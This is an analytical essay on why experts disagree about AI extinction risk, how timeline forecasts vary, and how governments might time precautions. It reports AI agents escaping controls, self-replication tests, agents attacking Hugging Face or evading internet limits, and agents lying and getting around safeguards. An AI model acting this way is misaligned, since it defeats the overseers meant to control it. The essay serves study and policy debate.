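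Even this small convergence owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, they said. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which doesn't suggest that they had become less worried. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

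Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well. Doubt about whether powerful AI is possible doesn't explain it either, because both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next and how fast. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So a sceptic with a p(doom) of 0.12% may still be predicting a disaster, but a slow one. Timing can't explain the whole disagreement, though, since the sceptics also doubted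 that AI systems would often develop deadly goals and that killing every last person would be easy.

The groups started from different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that they also saw the world as more resilient to catastrophe. The concerned group reasoned from the arrival of humans, which was fatal for large mammals on most continents, and expected the arrival of AI to do the same to us. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

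Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Someone known for defending a position well may be unusually hard to persuade, so two researchers picked at random might well have ended up with closer estimates.

### Why cruxes close so little of the gap

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that events would settle by 2030. The organisers asked for quick forecasts on 33 of these and detailed ones on four. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

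Good cruxes are rare for a mathematical reason. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If it doesn't, they should change it now. Suppose a concerned person is at 20%, a sceptic is at 1%, and both think a test is equally likely to find a dangerous ability or not. If the test finds one, they would move to 26% and 1.8%. If not, they would move to 14% and 0.2%. The gap, now 19 points, would become either 24.2 or 13.8, which still average 19.

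The same holds for any numbers. Two people who agree on how likely each test result is can't expect the test to bring their estimates closer on average. They can expect that only if they disagree about how the test will turn out. Suppose the concerned person thinks there is an 80% chance of a dangerous finding, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 22% if it came and lower it to 12% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance of a dangerous finding, and would move to 3% with one and 0.5% without. Their present estimates are still 20% and 1%, but a dangerous finding would leave the gap at 19 points and a reassuring one would cut it to 11.5.

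Looking for cruxes therefore largely means looking for near-term events that the two sides predict differently, and there seem to be few of them. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI broadly agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. If both groups expect roughly the same things to happen in the next few years, those events are unlikely to settle much of their disagreement.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy weren't strong cruxes for either group, so the rapid progress on tests since then isn't the kind of evidence these participants said would move them most.

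### Whether any crux has come true

The question about METR remains open until 2030. The closest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested whether models could copy themselves to other machines. Two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*. The institute added that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The question also requires an AI to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so these results meet at most part of it.

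The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the demonstration that sceptics asked for. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argued that the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He thought the main differences were that they didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic can reply that those two differences matter most, and the Breakthrough Journal writers blame the incident largely on OpenAI's choices. Since each side can explain the attack, it may do little to bring their estimates together, even if it is alarming.

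Three members of the concerned group lowered their estimates in 2023 because of the political response to AI. That reason for optimism has since weakened. At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. If the three still reason as they did, some of them have presumably raised their estimates. The institute could learn a lot by surveying the same 22 people again.

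### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in AI, about a tenth of those invited. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch off a system that misbehaved and considered the risks overstated. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

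The least worried respondents also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Overall, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to stay running and gather resources. (The figure in Field's summary, that only 21% had heard of it, is inconsistent with the 37% who said they knew at least a little about it.) Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

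Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That may help with people who are new to them, but a correlation can't show that ignorance causes the lack of worry, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The sceptics in the institute's study read about the danger for weeks, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Field's most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning.

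In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break Lex Fridman podcast guests' arguments about AI into chains of premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs.

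People on opposite sides of the extinction debate disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about current facts or values. LeCun, for example, expected personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail. He also thought breakthroughs would spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require complex software to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and that a single failure might be final.

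Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The comparison is still useful because it shows which parts of the dispute evidence could help settle. We can observe whether defensive AI keeps up with hostile AI as both improve, but not whether a guarantee will last forever. Someone could also agree with Yampolskiy that no such guarantee is possible and still put the risk this century at 1%.

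### Whether science can reach agreement in time

If the two sides already agree on most current facts, more facts of the same kind may not bring their estimates much closer. Ajeya Cotra of METR is more hopeful. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are decent evidence. Such strict rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years to form.

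Cotra is very worried about extinction, but she sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on p(doom) more than most people who share her worry do. She thinks that if governments demanded less scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

She also thinks the same strictness could get us killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025, a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design stopped working because participants left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their usual tasks without AI.

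Cotra is hopeful because there is now so much to study. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and all three have since happened. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She thinks scientists have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late. A reader asked how big that chance is, but the essay doesn't give a figure.

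Those old debates ended because people could watch what happened. Nobody can watch a superintelligent system escape or obey until someone has built one. But Cotra isn't asking scientists to agree on a p(doom). To support a standard for testing whether models deceive their users, for instance, they only need to agree that some models do and that this is dangerous enough to test for. That is a realistic aim, and people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 20% could both support it.

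Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks several basic disputes about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME, he puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause in AI development now. He uses the figure to express how unsettled these disputes are, and doesn't claim that it is precise.

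He used to give a range of 10–90%, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which cites the British newspaper the Express. He then decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of that range. He doesn't expect his estimate to leave the range before humanity has either survived or not.

The institute's cruxes support Irving's prediction that the dispute will last, but not his estimate of 50%. Being unsure about many things doesn't by itself imply an even chance of catastrophe, because the answer depends on how we divide up the question. If a catastrophe requires four separate things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 6%. If survival requires four such things to go right, the risk is about 94%. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts may be about which of these descriptions fits. Irving's view therefore most needs defending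 at the bottom of his range, 10%, which already excludes nearly all the superforecasters.

Cotra and Irving could both be right, because scientists might agree on how to test AI systems and still disagree as much as ever about whether superintelligence would kill us.

### How one outsider changed his mind

The studies so far mostly concern people who had already formed a view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes not yet having one. Until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Gowers to advise his new institute, and Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and had decided to find out.

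Gowers admits that he had been avoiding the subject because he feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to do something about it. This bias towards calm is probably common, although it is harder to see than the financial interests critics usually mention.

He pictures the debate as layers, with the objections that occur to anyone at first at the bottom, the standard replies above them, then replies to those replies, and so on. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places most of his old objections in the bottom layer and thinks they bored Yudkowsky. Since that conversation, he has read Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a day, found it better than he expected, and learned more about the attack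 on Hugging Face.

In his post, he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular estimate. He gave up a reason for dismissing the question. That was sensible once he discovered that the objection had a standard reply, but it doesn't show that the reply is correct. A reader who stops at the second layer will also tend to be more worried than one who stops at the third, since the layers alternate between the two sides. Sempere's warning about lopsided arguments also applies, since a newcomer's reading list will probably be lopsided in the same way.

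The participants in the institute's study had worked through many of these layers of argument and still remained far apart. Argument may be much better at moving newcomers from dismissal to uncertainty than at bringing informed people's estimates together. That would explain why public concern can spread quickly while the experts' estimates stay scattered, though evidence from one mathematician and 22 forecasters can't prove it.

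Other mathematicians have changed their minds because of what they saw at work. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) reports that 42 mathematicians who belong to the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. Terence Tao supports the letter but could not sign it because he has collaborated with AI companies, a rule that makes the letter harder to dismiss as industry hype. Green argues, correctly, that mathematicians can see independently how fast AI is developing. This is valuable evidence about speed, but mathematicians have no special insight into whether a faster AI would be harder to control.

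### Bodies that could build a shared judgement

The International AI Safety Report already collects the evidence on AI risk in one place. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit in 2023, and its first full edition appeared in 2025. Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

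Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks the report is the best summary of the evidence available. But in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he points out that the report's job is to bring evidence together and identify existing agreement, not to create more. It already takes more than a hundred people many months, so he wouldn't add to its duties.

He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and AI researchers respect it more than the political summits. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who work towards agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. When they can't agree, they say so, using fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and the reports can include rival interpretations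 and dissenting comments.

Recording dissent matters especially for AI, because a single figure would hide so much disagreement. A good report would state what nearly everyone accepts about present systems, list the test results that would worry both sides, and then describe the remaining dispute. The fixed terms would also help, provided the writers could say when they had no basis for choosing one.

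NeurIPS has weaknesses for this role. It depends heavily on money from AI companies, though Bommasani thinks its conflict-of-interest rules could manage that problem. Like the AI Impacts survey, it would probably miss some researchers at the leading companies. Cantrill's objection also applies, since few people at NeurIPS know much about epidemics or military strategy.

Speed is a bigger difficulty, because the IPCC publishes a full assessment about every five years. A five-year cycle that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 would end in 2028, and by then its early chapters would describe systems that hardly anyone used. An AI panel would have to publish short statements on narrow questions and revise them often. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. But Bommasani considers its function unclear and its future uncertain after President Trump's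 remarks to the UN in September 2025.

Such a panel might change minds even if it produced no new evidence. In the institute's study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their views by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something. That assumption would be wrong if the colleagues had only deferred to one another. The panel could guard against this by collecting its members' private estimates and reasons before they meet, and publishing them alongside the final report.

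## How uncertainty about timing should shape precaution

A scientific panel that takes five years to reach agreement could do a lot of good if dangerous AI is twenty years away, but very little if it is two years away. Governments also need years to train inspectors, write technical standards or negotiate a treaty, so they have to decide when to start without knowing how long they have.

### How widely the forecasts differ

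An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

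Their main evidence was a report that METR had released five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was progressing there about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

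The METR report is a good reason to take 2027 seriously but a weak basis for treating it as the expected date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi also moved to earlier dates but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait, though most of them are forecasting something different. The forecasting site Metaculus has collected predictions since Anthony (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Alexander gave his dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, before the METR report appeared. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecast what he calls transformative AI. The LEAP experts' forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

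| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | a superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | one system that passes a long Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | median June 2033, range October 2028 to June 2045 |
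| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology | median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | over half the panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

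The Metaculus median forecast for AGI had moved to October 2032 by late July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the forecast's definition of AGI is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

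In the last row, 2050 is the LEAP experts' median year for AGI, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median chance they gave of that happening was 80%. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not would therefore be later than 2050.

A government needs to know when it will be too late to act, and none of these milestones quite marks that point. Alexander distinguishes AGI from the point at which people could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap between the two is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Someone could therefore accept the earliest date in the table and still think years would remain to build safeguards.

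### Why the median is a poor guide

The forecasts have also moved back and forth. Lifland's median for AGI moved later during 2025, to 2033 in July and 2035 in November (*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*). In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, with Kokotajlo's moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

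Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. But a government that tied its preparations to one forecaster's median estimate would have relaxed in 2025 and rushed in 2026, and governments can't hire and dismiss inspectors that quickly.

Even a stable median would leave out what matters most, which is the chance that dangerous AI arrives early. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2038. One is sure that dangerous AI will arrive between 2036 and 2040, and the other shares Ord's view that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The first can safely put off a precaution that takes three years to prepare, but the second may not be able to. People likewise buy fire insurance because a serious fire is possible, even though the median home never has one.

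Ord gives a similar example using Kokotajlo's forecast from before the November update. Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of matching top human experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after that, with the remaining probability falling later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have no plan for the 65% chance that it happens at another time. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

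Finding out which expert is right wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because each expert is unsure too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty.

Planning for the whole range also means planning for late arrival. Ord notes that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different balance of power between the United States and China, and high unemployment caused by AI. Training researchers or founding an institution could do a lot of good by then. One commenter on his essay replied that most people should still focus on the next few years, because early arrival is more dangerous and work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes later. That is reasonable advice for one person choosing a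 career, but a government employs enough people to prepare for both early and late arrival.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why keeping a choice open can be valuable. In their example, a society that preserves a wild area can still develop it later, but if it develops the area and then learns that the wilderness was worth more, it can't get the wilderness back. Preserving the area can therefore be the better choice even when development looks slightly more valuable today. Claude Henry, a French economist, independently reached essentially the same conclusion that year. He showed that people who plan as if the average outcome were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

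Option value is what a society gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. Even someone who isn't cautious by temperament and cares only about average results should give something up for it, because the information is useless once there is no choice left to make.

Both adding AI safeguards early and waiting to add them can cause irreversible losses. Nobody can undo an extinction, so early safeguards preserve humanity's ability to decide later what kind of AI it wants. This is why Sunstein advises paying for the chance to prevent irreversible harm. But a government can't recover money it has spent on a useless safeguard, and ending a delay can't help a patient who has already died waiting for a medicine. Those losses favour waiting until we know whether the safeguard is needed.

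Waiting for better information about timing helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timing probably won't go away until transformative AI is upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible. If he is right, waiting is less useful than it seems.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive at an unknown date. If no safeguard is in place when it arrives, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, for an expected loss of 50. A safeguard would halve that chance, saving 25 units on average. It costs 4 units and takes three years to set up.

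A government could start now, or it could study the problem for three years and then decide. There is a 60% chance that the study will show the safeguard to be unnecessary, which would save the government the 4 units. Waiting therefore saves 60% of 4, or 2.4 units, on average.

If the government starts now, the safeguard protects people from the fourth year onwards. If it waits and finds that the safeguard is needed, protection begins in the seventh year. Nothing protects people in the first three years under either plan, so the plans differ in years four to six. If q is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in those years, waiting adds an expected loss of 25q. Waiting is therefore worse when

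25q > 2.4,

which means when q is above 9.6%.

The 5% is an average over what the study might find, so a 60% chance that the danger is zero implies a 40% chance that it is 12.5%. The example also assumes that the study always gives the right answer on time, that its answer is unrelated to when AI arrives, and that the government would build the safeguard if it proved necessary. It leaves out interest and the possibility that dangerous AI arrives in the first three years and makes the spending pointless.

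Changing one number at a time can move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Waiting is worse when q is above |
|---|---|
| none | 9.6% |
| the chance of catastrophe is 1%, not 5% | 48% |
| the chance of catastrophe is 10% | 4.8% |
| the study has a 90% chance of showing the safeguard unnecessary | 14.4% |
| the study has a 20% chance of showing this | 3.2% |
| the government can recover half the cost if it cancels | 4.8% |
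| the safeguard works for only half of the developers | 19.2% |

The threshold also falls if the study can be wrong. Suppose a reassuring result lowers the chance of catastrophe to 1% instead of zero, and there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives after the sixth year. Cancelling the safeguard then saves 4 units but adds 2.5 units to the expected loss. The average saving from waiting drops from 2.4 units to 0.9, and the threshold drops to 3.6%.

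The case for waiting is strongest when a safeguard is too expensive to justify now but a study could show that it is worthwhile. If this safeguard cost 40 units, starting now would not be worthwhile at any q, since it would save at most 25 on average. But if the study found that the danger was 12.5%, the safeguard would save 62.5 units if it was in place before dangerous AI arrived, so it would be worth its cost if the chance of that was at least 64%.

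### What the forecasts imply for years four to six

We can estimate q roughly from each forecast by treating its milestone as the arrival of dangerous AI and spreading the probability evenly between the dates given. Ord's forecast implies about 14% for years four to six, and Alexander's about 11%. The Metaculus forecast of October 2025 implies about 16%, if its range covers the middle half of the probability. The median LEAP answers imply about 5%. On the original numbers, starting now is better under the first three forecasts, and waiting is better under the LEAP one. These estimates are too rough for the difference between Alexander's 11% and the 9.6% threshold to mean much.

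People with the shortest timelines may not want this safeguard either. Someone who is 90% sure that dangerous AI will arrive within three years can give no more than a 10% chance to its arriving in years four to six. They would expect the safeguard to come too late and want something faster, such as a pause. Expecting dangerous AI in 2050 and expecting it next year can therefore both be reasons to reject the same slow precaution.

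### Preparing without committing

A government can also do part of the work now. Suppose it spends 1 unit on staff, designs and legal powers. If the study then shows that the safeguard is needed, it spends the other 3 units and finishes in one year instead of three, which leaves only year four uncovered. The expected cost is 1 plus 40% of 3, or 2.2 units, compared with 4 for building everything now and 1.6 for waiting.

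The next table shows the cost of each plan plus the expected loss in years four to six, assuming that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in each of those years.

| Chance of arrival in years four to six | Build now | Wait | Prepare now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 9.6% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

Preparing is the cheapest plan when the chance is between 3.6% and 21.6%. All four rough figures above, from 5% to 16%, fall in that range, so people who disagree about whether to build the safeguard now could agree to prepare it.

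The result depends on preparation saving two years. If it saved one year, preparing would be best only between 7.2% and 10.8%, and most of the agreement would disappear. Officials who propose to prepare should therefore be able to say what they will have ready and how much time it will save.

The table also makes waiting look better than it is, because it is based on the study giving an answer after three years. People who insist on proof of danger before acting have no such deadline. If the study took six years, waiting would leave years four to nine uncovered.

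### What RAND recommends

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position without a numerical model. Language models drafted this RAND report under the researchers' direction. It describes the usual argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much, but points out that this argument can justify almost any spending, because somebody can always name a possible catastrophe. Premature rules can also favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost.

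They recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including expert staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They want officials to say openly when other measures make sense only on a particular timeline, and to review those measures as evidence arrives.

They also match each kind of policy to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, since a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses if governments set up the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.

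This advice is sensible but incomplete for the shortest timelines. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the leaders of some AI companies are right about timing, many of these preparations won't be ready in time. They therefore recommend starting immediately and favouring measures that governments can carry out quickly.

### Triggers and who controls them

A government that prepares now still has to decide when to go further. It can choose a trigger in advance, meaning an observable event that puts a precaution into force or lifts it. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research did something similar when they eased their rules after tests showed that the danger was small.

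Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reconsider any plan based on a long timeline if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them.

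If a company writes a safety threshold, holds the evidence and interprets it, the threshold will constrain the company only when the company chooses. The METR report is a good example. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appears already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

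Companies also see the evidence before anyone else. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably believe the pace hadn't changed since 2024 apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released.

RAND's warning is persuasive for drastic measures but less so for cheap ones. A halt costing trillions of dollars shouldn't begin just because one test score passes a threshold, since the test might be faulty. But a score could automatically start an outside audit, for example, and a government could require officials to publish their reasons if they then decided to do nothing.

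*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their crisis response plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act, though someone independent would still have to judge whether the trigger had occurred.

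### Laws that start in January 2027

Two American states are about to require some of the information that triggers depend on. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

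In New York, developers of the most powerful models will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they will have 24 hours to warn the appropriate authority. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will also have to publish a safety framework and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are particularly useful because the strongest models may spend months inside a company before the public sees them.

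These laws are mainly preparation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which stops a company from training a dangerous model. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

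Even modest rules are slow to take effect. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's reporting law on 27 March 2026, nine months before it takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). With the same delay, a law signed at the end of 2026 would begin in the autumn of 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right about the date, a government that waited for a superhuman researcher before passing its first reporting law would act too late.

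### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said, also in August, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

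In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluating or otherwise using its most capable models with tools. According to the Press Trust of India, this followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

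These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for weeks without waiting for its rivals, but weaker evidence that companies will stop in time. Each pause came after something had gone wrong, and outsiders can't easily check a condition that depends on the company's own confidence. The first warning from a system that could really escape control might be more serious than a message to a chatbot.

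Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards. Under the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that pausing alone might only help less careful rivals, and that argument has some force. But the commitment is most needed in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to take risks, and it probably wouldn't apply then because no company is likely to have a significant lead.

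### Rivals and lost benefits

A precaution taken by one company is less valuable if a rival doesn't stop. In the earlier example, the threshold for starting immediately doubled to 19.2% when the safeguard worked for only half of the developers. This is a reason to seek an agreement that covers every developer, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher if an American company built one soon. If so, racing ahead wouldn't keep the technology from a rival for long.

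Such agreements are hard to reach when nobody knows where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A shared trigger could help by giving companies a common threshold, even if nobody is sure that threshold is exactly right. A company that would refuse to stop alone might accept a rule that also binds its competitors.

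Delayed benefits are a stronger objection to long halts than to preparation, but a halt can cost less if it includes a way to end early. The five-year halt from earlier sections costs $6 trillion, or $1.2 trillion a year. If there is a 60% chance that evidence after two years will show the halt to be unnecessary, and the government would then lift it, the average cost falls to about $3.8 trillion, with no loss of protection in the cases where the danger is real.

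People who would have benefited from AI in those two years still lose out, and some of them may die. Ending the halt early reduces that harm but can't reverse it.

### If the early date passes quietly

Warnings tied to a year can also discredit the people who make them if the year passes without incident. Ord expected *AI 2027* to discredit its authors in this way, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, because many news outlets had presented its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. Anthropic has taken a similar risk by predicting powerful AI by early 2027. An earlier Redwood Research article, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of that at about 6%.

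If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that would be evidence against the shortest timelines, but it wouldn't refute them. Suppose we are evenly split between a fast view, which gives such a researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and a slow view, which gives it 5%. If none arrives that year, we should lower our confidence in the fast view from 50% to about 30%. People who had heard only the fast view's date, and not its probability, might mistakenly lower their confidence to zero.

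Warnings about AI catastrophe already have trouble persuading people. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees "maybe 20%" odds that within a year problems with misaligned AI will leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg finds it strange that researchers discuss such a prospect with charts and careful qualifications, and thinks most people who believed it would be frantic. Surgeons and pilots also stay calm in emergencies, so tone is poor evidence about the risk. But Shlegeris's estimate implies a roughly 80% chance that nothing of the kind will happen within the year, and if nothing does, an already doubtful public may remember only the alarm.

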